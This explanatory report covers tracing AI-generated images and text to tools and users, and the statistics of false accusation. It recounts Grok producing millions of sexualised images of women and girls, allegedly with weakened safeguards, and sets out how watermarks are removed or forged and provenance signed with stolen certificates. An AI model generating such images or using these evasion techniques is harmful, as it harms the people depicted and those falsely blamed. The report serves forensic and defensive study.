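# Tracing who created AI-generated content, and how innocent people come to be blamed

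## What it means to say who created a piece of synthetic content

Attributing synthetic content means finding out which tool, account or person produced it. Synthetic content is any image, recording, video or text that an AI system produced or substantially altered, so the term covers both a wholly invented photograph and a real one in which software has replaced the clothes. Police attribute content when someone reports a sexual image she never posed for, and platforms do so before they close an account. Schools and employers do it too, usually with far less equipment, when a fake of a pupil or colleague is shared in a group chat.

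Tracing synthetic content leads to an attribution claim, which is a statement that a particular tool, account or person produced or spread a particular item. A misattribution names the wrong tool, account or person, or puts the right person in the wrong role. For example, a boy who forwarded a fake nude has done something wrong and may have broken the law, but if he did not make it, a claim that he did is a misattribution.

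### The people behind the word "creator"

A single AI-generated image can involve at least seven parties: the company that runs the model, the holder of the account, the person who typed the request, anyone who edited the result, the account that posted the earliest known copy, the people who passed it on, and the person in the picture. Several of these were involved in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Soon after Grok gained an image-altering feature in late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that this produced millions of sexualised images, mainly of women and girls.

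The maker of a synthetic image is the person who had the AI system produce it. The maker usually holds the account that sent the request, though someone else may have used that account. The first known poster is the account behind the earliest copy that investigators have found, which may not be the earliest copy that exists. A reposter is someone who shared a copy that another person made or posted. The first poster is not always the maker, though people tend to assume so. Grok, for example, has a public account on X where users can ask it to alter a picture, according to a press report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), and that account published the results. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour from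 the @Grok account over one day. The first poster of these images was the chatbot's account, and the maker was whoever had typed the request. Many of the source photographs were ones that people had posted of themselves, so tracing an altered image back to one of those photographs leads to the victim's account.

Editing also makes it harder to say who created an image, since several people and tools may have been involved. In *TRACEMARK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a hidden mark for services that edit an existing picture according to a typed instruction, such as making someone's hair blond. Their system identifies the user who requested the edit. They state that this does not imply ownership or authorship of the image, and that their method does not reconstruct the sequence of users when there were several edits.

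Legal terms divide the parties differently. The European Union's AI Act requires the "deployer" of an AI system to disclose deep fakes, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that this term excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate at home made the picture but is probably not a deployer. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) distinguishes the user who requests child sexual abuse material from the person legally responsible for the model, who may be a researcher, a company's legal representative or an independent developer. It examines when that person is criminally liable for what the user requested.

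Lawsuits over Grok have blamed both its users and the companies behind it. Musk warned that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (Talking Points Memo, *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*). In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, already under arrest on charges of sexually exploiting minors, for allegedly misusing Grok (Geo News, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'*, 2026). The same month a British member of parliament, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into the chatbot. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes her case as a test of an AI firm's liability for its outputs. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that the company had deliberately given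 Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. All of these complaints could succeed, because a user can be guilty of making an image and a company liable for making that easy, but the evidence that settles one question does little to settle the other.

### The chain of inference

To accuse a person of harm through synthetic content, an inquiry has to establish five things:

1. The item is synthetic.
2. This tool produced it.
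3. This account requested it.
4. This person was using the account.
5. This person intended the harm or caused it.

Each of the five links in the chain needs its own evidence. An investigator who is 90% sure of each link, assuming the earlier links hold, should be only about 59% sure of the whole chain (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Attempts to trace synthetic content to its creator can fail at different points. In New Hampshire, a jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, interprets the verdict as a sign of how hard it has become to prove that an item is AI-generated, though juries do not publish their reasons. Forgery can also make an item appear to come from a model that did not produce it. *MetaSeal* (2025) describes how many watermarking methods stamp the same pattern on every image, which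 lets an attacker alter an unrelated picture until the detector accepts it as marked. The developer is then blamed for something its model never made. Even when an item is traced to the right account, the account holder may not have made it, because people share accounts and have them stolen.

Knowing who made an item does not settle what that person intended, which requires further evidence. An Australian court sentenced a man who had created and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl, the first sentence under the country's federal deepfake laws. He avoided jail after the judge found "no malicious motive", according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

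An accusation can be false even when several links in the chain of attribution hold. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a signed user identifier in every generated image and reading it whenever a classifier flags a post as harmful. The paper illustrates the need with a harmless AI-generated picture of a crowded street that becomes a threat when posted above the words "I know your address". Suppose a woman generated that picture for her travel blog, and a stranger copied it and added the caption. The picture is synthetic, the tool is correctly identified, the identifier leads to her account, and she was the person using it. All four links hold, but the claim that she threatened someone is false. The design makes this mistake easy because the classifier judges the picture and caption together, while the identifier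 belongs only to the picture.

In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest stopping attribution at the narrowest level that the evidence justifies. They distinguish between attribution to a model, a service and a user, and note that the person who publishes an item may not have generated it. In the blogger's case, the evidence would justify saying only that the picture came from her account, and an investigator would then have to ask who wrote the caption.

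### Four kinds of evidence

Some tools leave a trace in what they make. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states which tool made or edited the file and when. A watermark is a hidden signal that a tool adds to content as it generates it, and that a detector can read. A user-level watermark also identifies the account that requested the content. Text can be watermarked too. According to Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, by August 2026 Anthropic had explained how it watermarks the writing of its model Claude, and Google appeared to do something similar with Gemini. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a provenance record since it was signed, but the record will lack any event that nobody recorded, and a screenshot may lose the record entirely. A missing mark doesn't rule out a particular model, Jia and colleagues note, because people can run a model without its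 marking component.

The service that runs a model may also log which account requested what and with which version, while the platform where the item appeared holds the details of the accounts that posted it. These records can be excellent evidence for the third link. The obstacles Guan and colleagues list are privacy, the need for cooperation from firms in other jurisdictions, and users who run open models on home computers, for whom no log exists. A developer who releases only the model, without an app or service, cannot store anyone's requests.

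Network records tie an account to a connection. A platform can log the internet address used to sign in, and an internet provider can often say which subscriber had that address at that minute. But the subscriber may be a parent, a landlord or a café rather than the person who signed in. Guan and colleagues mention softer signals that link accounts on different sites, such as a repeated username, similar patterns of activity, traces of a device, or browser cookies. Their system depends on the last step of linking an identifier to a person, which they did not test.

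When no mark or log survives, investigators rely on resemblance. A detector estimates from the file alone whether it is synthetic. Regularities in the output, a kind of model fingerprint, may point to a family of generators. Other software compares a text with samples of people's writing to identify a possible author. These methods don't need a company's cooperation, so they appeal to a school that has a printout and a list of pupils. But they can also implicate an innocent person who writes like the guilty one.

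### Checking one suspect and searching everyone

Each of these methods can produce a false match, a result that links an item to someone who did not produce it. The number of false matches to expect depends heavily on whether the investigator is doing verification or identification. In verification, the investigator checks whether the evidence fits one named suspect. In identification, the investigator checks everyone on a list to find whoever fits.

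If a test wrongly matches an innocent person once in 100,000 comparisons, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of implicating an innocent man whom police already suspect. If a company runs the same test against a million accounts, about ten innocent accounts will match, whether or not the million include the maker's. The test is equally good in both cases, but the company's search gives it a million chances to be wrong. The cases also differ in prior probability, meaning how likely a given person was to be the maker before anyone knew the test's result.

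Another weakness of searching is that some candidate always fits best. Wu and colleagues report that their system picked the right user among 500 with 87.5% mean accuracy. That is far better than the 1 in 500 expected from guessing, but the system still picked the wrong registered user about one time in eight. The test images came from the same pools as the training images, so the figure does not show how well the system would do on new pictures. It selects the user whose reference pattern is closest to the image, even when the image has no mark in it. Wu and colleagues say that real use would require a calibrated way to reject unmarked images and unknown users. Without one, if the maker used a different service, the search will still return an account, and its holder will be innocent.

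A suspect found through a search has to be verified with evidence that the search did not use and that could have failed independently of it. If an investigator searches a million accounts, gets one name and then "confirms" the match by running the same test on that person again, the second run adds no evidence.

### Why name anyone, and what a wrong name costs

Attribution matters first to the people pictured. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that police have failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases. The obstacles included anonymous or overseas users and unanswered requests to X. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, calls conviction rates for sharing intimate images without consent, real or synthetic, "woefully low". Greater Manchester Police (2026) was asked how many investigations it had opened into Grok images between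 1 December 2025 and 13 January 2026, the weeks when the surge in such images began. The force searched its sexual-offence records for the keyword "AI" and found nothing about Grok or X. This is weak evidence, because the search would have missed records that described an image as "fake" or "edited", but it suggests that few such complaints had become cases that a search could find.

Without the creator's name, a victim can ask a platform to take an image down but has no individual to sue, and a prosecutor has nobody to charge. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) argues that requiring creators and platforms to disclose their part in synthetic content should, at least in theory, make it easier to assess responsibility when someone is harmed. Someone who has made such images without consequence also has little reason to stop, and Guan and colleagues defend attribution partly because the prospect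 of it may deter people.

Someone falsely accused of making sexual images of a classmate may face arrest, exclusion from school or the loss of a job, and a correction some weeks later may not reach the people who heard the charge. The classmate is harmed too, because investigators usually stop looking for the maker once they believe they have found him. Even accurate tracing can harm innocent people. Jia and colleagues warn that persistent identifiers can expose confidential activity and vulnerable users.

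No setting of the tools eliminates both false matches and missed ones. In the million-account search, tightening the test until it wrongly matches an innocent account only once in ten million comparisons cuts the expected number of false matches from ten to 0.1. But reposted images have often been compressed and cropped, which damages the mark, so a stricter test will also miss the real maker more often, and some inquiries will end with nobody named. How strict the test should be depends on what happens to the person who matches. A platform might reasonably hide a post for a day on evidence too weak to justify expelling anyone.

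For most available tools, a match is best used as an investigative lead, which justifies further inquiry but is not enough for an accusation or arrest. Jia and colleagues say a detector score may be good enough to decide what to review first and still be far too weak for a public accusation. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), which presents a watermark for tracing leaked images to the users who received them, describes its score as probabilistic evidence that should not be used alone as proof of wrongdoing. It recommends considering the score alongside access logs, audit records and human review, with a policy for appeals.

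## Check that the content is synthetic and which tool made it

Investigators who look for the maker of a fake are assuming that the content is fake. People often don't check this, because the complaint usually comes from someone who says the picture is false. If the picture is real, anyone accused of making it with AI is innocent of that charge. This happened to a mother in Pennsylvania, whose case was reported around the world as an early deepfake crime.

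### The Pennsylvania cheerleading case

In July 2020 the people running a competitive cheerleading gym north of Philadelphia began receiving anonymous texts about one of their cheerleaders. The texts came with pictures and videos of the girl and complained that nobody was taking her behaviour seriously. Over the following weeks the sender also texted the mothers of three cheerleaders. Some of the images showed the girls drinking, vaping or apparently nude. One mother told the Hilltown Township police that the images were deepfakes.

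The police traced the texts competently. According to the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Raffaela Marie Spone* (2023), Detective Louis Bell found that all the numbers belonged to users of Pinger, a texting app. Pinger's records tied them to an internet address associated with Raffaela Spone, whose daughter trained at the same gym. Officers seized Spone's phone, and data on it confirmed that it had sent the texts. Spone did not dispute writing them on appeal.

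Nobody did comparable work on the images. Police charged Spone in March 2021, and the district attorney, Matthew Weintraub, called a press conference. Prosecutors said she had sent coaches fake photos and videos of her daughter's rivals to force them off the team (*A Bucks County woman created 'deepfake' videos to harass rivals*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Spone's lawyers later counted more than 6,000 articles linking her to deepfakes.

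The technical finding came from a local officer, Matthew Reiss, who swore in an affidavit that a program had mapped a still image of a girl onto an existing video. Asked how he knew, he said he had relied on his "naked eye", according to The Daily Dot's *Case against 'deepfake mom' falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*. The police had never found the original file of the best-known clip, in which a cheerleader appears to vape. They had a phone recording of it playing on what looked like a laptop. Gizmodo, which reviewed the court papers in 2023, reports that Reiss testified that he had no training in spotting deepfakes.

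Specialists doubted the claim within days. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, pointed out that the vape pen, the girl's hand and the smoke all passed in front of her face, and that her face moved out of the frame. The face-swapping tools of 2021 handled both badly. A teammate later swore she had watched a friend film the video at a sleepover. She and her mother also said they had contacted the district attorney's office on the day of the press conference to correct the story.

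At a hearing on 14 May 2021 prosecutors backed away from the deepfake claim, and Weintraub conceded that the original assessment "may not end up being accurate". They continued with the harassment case but dropped three counts of cyber harassment of a child on the first day of the trial, in March 2022. The jury convicted Spone of three counts of harassment, which in Pennsylvania covers repeated anonymous communication with intent to harass, annoy or alarm. She received three years' probation, and the Superior Court upheld the convictions in November 2023. The verdict concerned the anonymous texts, and no jury has found that she made or altered an image.

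Spone sued Weintraub, the two officers and others in federal court in January 2023, alleging fabricated evidence and defamation. A district judge dismissed the suit, holding that her harassment convictions barred the fabricated-evidence claim. In the latest known ruling, *Raffaella Spone v. Matthew Reiss* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the convictions did not bar that claim. It agreed that her complaint was inadequate because it did not set out facts showing that any official knew the evidence was false when swearing to it, but it sent the case back so that the district judge could consider letting her amend the complaint.

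Spone's federal defamation claim failed by two votes to one. The majority held that harm to reputation alone does not violate the US Constitution. Judge Arianna Freeman disagreed, noting that Spone also had to prepare a defence against charges that, she said, officials knew did not apply. Courthouse News' *Cheerleader's mom urges Third Circuit to make police pay for faulty case* (2025) reports that at the appeal hearing another judge, Peter Phipps, asked to see something the prosecution had manufactured rather than "wrongly believed". Under that approach, such a suit is unlikely to succeed against officials who carelessly but honestly name the wrong person.

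The police had good evidence of who sent the texts, which may have made their untested belief about the images easier to accept. They could easily have tested that belief by asking the girls at the sleepover whether anyone had filmed it. The experts' argument would be much weaker today, because video generators handle smoke and moving hands far better than they did in 2021. Investigators would now have to check a similar clip against witness accounts, the original file or any traces left by the tool that made it.

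### Detectors

A forensic detector takes a file and returns a score or a label, such as "probably AI-generated". Some also return the generator that likely produced the file. Developers train detectors on real and synthetic examples, so a detector works best on output from generators included in its training data.

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculate that the company's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. They cite research that put the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors below 70% on difficult test sets, meaning that more than three in ten flagged pictures were genuine. Deliberate attacks can push the share of deepfakes that a detector catches below 30%. Pictures that AI has only partly altered are harder to judge than wholly generated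 ones, and audio is hard because voices, languages and recording quality vary so much. A phone recording of a laptop screen, which was all the Hilltown police had, would be a poor input for any detector.

As detectors improve, people trust their mistakes more. Young and colleagues worry most about fakes that a trusted detector passes as real. The opposite error is worse for an innocent person. If a detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph as synthetic, the police have a supposed fake to investigate, and the person who took or posted it becomes the obvious suspect.

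A detector can also help to discredit a real picture even when it makes no mistake. Someone can feed the picture into an image generator, ask for a close copy and run the copy through a detector, which correctly labels it synthetic. They then present the result as proof that the original is fake. An investigator should ask which file the detector examined and where it came from.

### Signed records

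Cameras, editing programs and AI services can attach a provenance record to a file when they create or change it. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA record, called a manifest, contains statements about how the file was made and whether and where someone edited it. It also contains a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that stops matching if the contents change. The signer, usually the company that runs the AI service or makes the camera or software, then digitally signs the whole record.

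Software checks a manifest by reading it, confirming that the signer's certificate is valid and on a list of trusted signers, and computing the file's hash again to compare it with the one in the manifest. If all of this checks out, nobody has altered the file or the manifest's statements since they were signed. This can be very strong evidence of which tool made the file, for example when an AI company both generates pictures and signs their manifests on its secure servers.

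A signed manifest can still contain false statements. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of an ordinary PC can control every program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, and may be able to get the computer to sign a false one. They expect that signing on personal devices will lead to some real content being labeled synthetic in its manifest. Newer versions of the C2PA standard let a certificate show how secure the signing device was, but platforms still have to decide how to present that to users.

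A valid manifest normally identifies a tool or a company. It may show which company's image generator produced a picture and when, but it won't show who asked for the picture unless someone chose to include an identity. Without that, an investigator who wants a name needs the company's account records.

A screenshot does not keep the original file's C2PA manifest, and a platform may discard the manifest when it processes an upload. Checking software then finds nothing, just as it would for a picture that never had a record. Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to give no result until more tools adopt C2PA. California's AI Transparency Act is due to require large platforms to keep such records from January 2027, where technically feasible.

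A missing record therefore proves nothing about where a picture came from or whether a suspect removed the record on purpose. A boy who saved a fake from a group chat may have a copy without the record and never have known that one existed.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when a platform discards the manifest. One of the best-known is SynthID, which Google builds into the images, audio, video and text its models generate. A matching detector looks for the pattern. A positive result suggests that a system using SynthID generated or edited at least part of the file. A negative result does not rule out AI generation, because the file may come from a generator that does not use SynthID, or someone may have damaged the mark. Like a manifest, a watermark leads only to a tool or provider, unless it is a user-level watermark.

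Young and colleagues propose linking manifests and watermarks. The provider stores a copy of the manifest in a database and embeds its reference number in the watermark. If the manifest is missing from the file, a checker reads the number, retrieves the copy and compares the hash recorded in it with the file's hash. A match restores a high-confidence result. But many platforms compress uploaded images, and a compressed image will not match the hash even if it looks the same. The checker can then identify the record the watermark refers to, but cannot confirm that the image is the same.

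They also consider fingerprints, which here are hashes designed to stay the same after small changes, so that a company can search a database for similar files. Two different images can share a fingerprint, so a person should review any match. Young and colleagues identified 60 combinations of results across the three methods, and only 20 justified high confidence. They recommend showing the public only those 20 and leaving the weaker signals to forensic investigators, who can combine them with other evidence.

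Attackers can remove watermarks or forge them. Researchers have removed invisible marks from images almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and paraphrasing weakens marks in text. *MetaSeal* described how an attacker can make an unrelated picture pass as marked. Publishing a detector makes both attacks easier, because an attacker can keep altering a file and testing it until the result changes. Keeping the detector private protects the mark, but may leave an accused person no way to test the result except by asking the company that reported it.

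### Real pictures with genuine AI marks

A picture can carry a genuine AI mark and still show a real event. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, such as erasing a small object in the background. The tool correctly signs the result as partly AI-modified and adds its watermark. A crude checker then labels the photograph AI-generated, and viewers conclude that the event never took place, although nobody has forged anything and each program has worked as designed.

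If someone had made such an edit to the background of the vaping video, a watermark check would have come back positive. The police would then have had stronger evidence than an officer's eyesight for the same wrong conclusion. The AI company's logs might have led them to the person who tidied the background, and they would have accused that person of inventing the scene. Someone can make such an edit without malice, or even without knowing it, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically.

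Young and colleagues therefore want checking tools to show which parts of a picture were edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. An investigator should ask whether AI changed the parts that matter to the accusation, which in the vaping video would be the girl's face, the pen and the smoke.

Fakes can also carry false evidence that they are real. In another of their scenarios, an attacker removes the marks from an AI image, takes a screen capture and signs it with a stolen certificate as if a camera had taken it. The signature will pass until someone reports the theft and the certificate comes off the trusted list. Older unsigned metadata, such as the date that many cameras store in a photo, is easier to fake because anyone can edit it. An investigator who uses those dates to work out who had a picture first may accuse the wrong person.

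### Naming the company behind a text

There is less to check in text. Only some text formats, such as PDFs and Office documents, can hold C2PA records, and a message pasted into a chat has none. Investigators are more likely to rely on how the text reads, and AI models have recently become very good at judging that.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from a single text if a person or an AI had written it. On a large collection of documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, and the commercial detector Pangram flagged none. The error rate rose to 0.5% on recent news articles, though some of those may really have been AI-written. The models did worse when a person had supplied the ideas and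 an AI had written or polished the words, and even the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the AI's part in only 81% of such texts. The researchers counted even light polishing as AI writing, including edits that typically changed 2% of the words. Someone who writes a threat and has a chatbot correct the grammar is still the author of the threat, even if a detector flags the text as AI-written.

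Desai and colleagues then had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked five models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each of the five named the right lab or the exact model.

| Model naming the source | Right lab: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right lab: texts from the other eight labs | Exact model: all texts |
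|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each wrongly attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and at least 89% of those by GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI's GPT.

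One possible cause is distillation, in which a lab collects a large number of answers from another model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model can pick up habits of style as well as skills. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese labs of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. If Kimi K3 learned from Claude's answers, a program that judges by style could recognise Claude's habits in Kimi K3's text and wrongly attribute it to Anthropic.

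The models may also have been guessing a famous name when they did not recognise the writer. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the open models' texts that were credited to Claude, because those texts show few of Claude's distinctive traits. The exceptions are Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose texts have traits such as Claude's dry wit, which is much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts. This fits the reports of distillation but does not prove them, since a resemblance in style could have other causes.

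The 98% figure for Opus 5.5 means that when one of the three big labs produced a text, Opus 5.5 nearly always named the right one. It is not the chance that a text credited to Claude is Claude's. If an investigator had 100 texts each from Claude, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Opus 5.5 would credit to Claude about 98 of the Claude texts and at least 89 from each of the others. Only about a third of those roughly 276 texts would be Claude's.

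Such an error could send the police to Anthropic for the records of someone who had used Kimi. Anthropic would have no record of the request, and the investigators might lose weeks. The error would be worse if there were already suspects. Suppose a school is trying to find out who generated an abusive story about a teacher, and only one of three suspected pupils has a Claude account. That pupil would seem to be responsible, although someone else could have generated the story with Kimi.

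Naming the exact model is much less reliable. Opus 5.5 named none of the 24 models released in 2026, and Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of their 1,792 texts. They usually named an older model from the same lab. An investigator should not ask a company to search only the records of the version an AI model names, or rule out a suspect because they lacked access to that version.

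## Trace a hidden mark to a user account

Once investigators know which company's model made an item, they still have to find one customer among what may be millions. A user-level watermark can help. When a harmful picture turns up on a forum, the company reads the identifier hidden in it and looks up the account in a registry. Wu and colleagues see such a mark as a way to link a circulating picture back to the service's record of the request. But if the registry mixed up two customers' identifiers, the company could read the mark correctly and still accuse the wrong customer.

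### From enrolment to a match

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure. When a customer registers, the company gives the account its own string of bits (ones and zeros) and stores it in the registry. The company embeds that string in every picture the account requests. To trace a picture, the company extracts its string, counts how many bits agree with each string in the registry, and picks the account with the highest count. Cropping or compressing a picture can change some of the bits, so the company has to accept imperfect matches. But if even the highest count falls below a set threshold, the company should treat the picture as unmarked and name nobody.

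The system that Guan and colleagues built shows what the embedding involves. The service first signs a message containing the user's ID with a private key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature for another user, but the signature is 1,024 bits long and the check fails if a single bit is wrong. Guan and colleagues tried three methods that write the whole signature into the picture. JPEG compression destroyed it in every image. (Their table and text disagree about how these three methods coped with blur.)

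Their sturdier methods carry much less information. The service computes a hash of the signature, keeps 32 bits of it and spreads them through the picture as faint noise, a technique called spread-spectrum marking. One version uses a wavelet transform to separate the picture's broad shapes from its fine detail, and hides the noise in the broad shapes because blurring damages those least. Each bit has its own segment, where the software adds a noise pattern for a one and subtracts it for a zero. To read the bit, the software measures whether the segment correlates with the pattern or its opposite. Damage to some of the pixels rarely reverses the result, because the measurement covers the whole segment.

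Guan and colleagues marked 1,100 images, damaged copies of them and tried to verify the marks. The wavelet method succeeded on 98.3% of images after either a light blur or resizing, but on only 77.4% after JPEG compression. They also tested an existing watermark called TrustMark. On undamaged images, the software found the mark in 942 of 1,097 and read all 942 correctly. After the blur, it found a mark in 373 images and read the wrong identifier in seven of them. Those seven errors could do more harm to an innocent person than the hundreds of lost marks, which would let makers escape.

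This was a test of verification, in which the software compared the identifier recovered from each image with the one the researchers had put in. It never had to find that identifier among other people's. The 98.3% is therefore the share of blurred images whose recovered identifier still matched the original. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often an image would match the wrong account.

### Searching a million accounts

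A simple calculation shows why that matters, although its result is an illustration and not the error rate of Guan and colleagues' system. After the blur, their wavelet marks came back with between 3% and 22% of the bits wrong, which is one to seven bits out of 32. Suppose a company wants to recognise all of these marks and so accepts any account whose identifier differs from the recovered string in at most seven places. Suppose also that the identifiers are random, so that each bit of an innocent account's identifier agrees with the recovered string half the time. There are 2³² possible strings, about 4.3 billion, and 4,514,873 of them lie within seven bits of the recovered one. The chance that an innocent account matches is therefore

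4,514,873 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00105, or about 1 in 950.

In a registry of a million accounts, about 1,050 innocent ones will match.

This weakness is almost invisible if the police ask the company about only one suspect, because a test that wrongly matches one innocent person in 950 sounds impressive. A laboratory could easily miss it too, since comparing 1,100 pictures with one wrong account each would produce only about one false match on average. The weakness is obvious in a search of the registry, where the same rule returns a thousand names.

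The company could hide it again by reporting only the closest account, but that account may still be the wrong one. If the mark read from the maker's picture had seven wrong bits, about 270 innocent accounts would match it better than the maker's own. If the picture came from a different service and has no mark at all, there is still about a seven in ten chance that the closest of the million accounts will match it on at least 29 of the 32 bits. An expert could truthfully tell a court that 29 of 32 bits matched, even though the account holder had nothing to do with the picture.

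Tolerating fewer wrong bits helps quickly:

| Wrong bits allowed out of 32 | Chance that one innocent account matches | Innocent matches expected among a million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 950 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 1 in 17,700 | 57 |
| 3 | 1 in 780,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 in 130 million | 0.008 |

But a company that allows only one wrong bit will miss many damaged copies. 32 bits are also too few for a million customers. If the company assigned identifiers at random without checking for duplicates, about 116 pairs of accounts would share an identifier, and even a perfect reading of a shared identifier would point to two accounts.

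### Setting a threshold for the whole registry

Longer identifiers make it much easier to choose how many bits must match. *CLaW* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 48-bit marks against a registry of a million accounts. When 44 bits had to match, an unmarked picture matched an account in 0.05% of searches, and the system traced 98.5% of marked pictures to the right account. Requiring 45 bits reduced false matches to 0.01% and correct traces to 97.3%.

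Jiang and colleagues give a formula for how the risk grows. If an unmarked picture matches any one account with probability p, and the company assigned the identifiers independently, it matches at least one of s accounts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

Under the 32-bit rule that allows seven wrong bits, an ordinary holiday photo would have a 10% chance of matching at least one customer of a service with 100 customers, and a 65% chance if the service had 1,000.

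They also propose giving customers identifiers that are as different from each other as possible. This makes damage less likely to turn one customer's mark into another's. It can't reduce the average number of accounts that a random string matches, which depends only on how many accounts there are and how many wrong bits the company allows.

They also suggest searching fewer people, for example by leaving out customers whom the company has verified offline, or by using internet addresses and behaviour to pick out suspicious accounts. Cutting the search from a million accounts to 1,000 would reduce the expected false matches in the 32-bit example from 1,050 to about one. But the company may leave out the maker, and then everyone it still searches is innocent.

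A company can also start by choosing δ, the highest chance it will accept that a search names any innocent person. If there are N accounts, each account's test must have a false-match rate of at most δ/N. With δ set to 1% and a million accounts, that is 1 in 100 million. *Beyond Bit Matching* tested this rule with the same δ on registries of 1,000 to a million accounts. The searches named an innocent user in 1.0% to 1.2% of trials, close to the chosen limit.

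That budget is for one search. A company that ran 1,000 searches a year would expect about ten of them to name someone innocent, so it would need a much smaller δ. The same problem arises when a platform scans everything its users post. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which 0.1% have a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones.

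### How much text it takes to name an account

A text watermark works through the choice of words. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, worked out how much text is needed to identify one user among N. In their scheme, each account has a secret key, a long list of random numbers. A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and here the key's numbers supply the randomness. The text is statistically the same as unmarked text, but someone who has the model and the registry of keys can try each key to see which one would have produced exactly these words.

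An innocent person's key might produce the same words by coincidence. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the first line of the national anthem. Each word is almost certain given the ones before it, so nearly every key produces the same line, and a perfect match with a suspect's key doesn't show that the suspect generated it.

Li and colleagues measure this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the unmarked model would write the text. An innocent user's key reproduces the text with the same probability p. To keep the risk to each innocent user below δ/N, the decoder should name a user only when p is below δ/N, or equivalently when the surprisal exceeds log(N/δ). Otherwise it should return nothing, even if a key fits. The risk that any innocent user is named is then at most δ, for texts of any length.

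The decoder needs about log(N/δ)/h tokens, where N is the number of accounts, δ is the accepted probability of a false accusation, and h is the entropy rate, the average surprisal per token. With a million accounts and a δ of 1%, the threshold log(N/δ) is about 18.4 in natural logarithms. Li and colleagues measured an entropy rate of 3.8 per token for GPT-2, a small older language model, and 2.34 for the newer Qwen2.5. At those rates the decoder needs about five tokens for GPT-2 and eight for Qwen2.5, less than a sentence. Very predictable text, such as a standard legal notice with a rate of 0.1, would take about 184 tokens.

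Under this formula, at Qwen2.5's rate, a company could make the permitted level of false accusations a thousand times lower with about three more tokens. In simulations with up to 4.3 billion users, a decoder that used the threshold kept the rate of false accusations at or below 11% of the permitted level. A decoder that named a user whose key fitted, without applying the threshold, exceeded the permitted level by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

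The proof assumes that nobody has edited the text. The decoder checks the text token by token, so if the maker changes even one word, the right key no longer fits. People who send threats or hand in generated essays often change a word or two, so investigators should not expect to trace a real message from only five tokens. Li and colleagues do not know whether a decoder that tolerates edits could match their formula or would need more text, and they call this the sharpest open problem their work raises.

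They also show that a text can be long enough to prove that a machine wrote it but too short to show who asked for it. Many text watermarks influence the model's word choices without fully determining them. A common design uses the key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list and makes the model favour those words. To check a text, the company counts its green words. When Li and colleagues ran this on GPT-2, about 62% of tokens were green under the right key and 25% under anyone else's.

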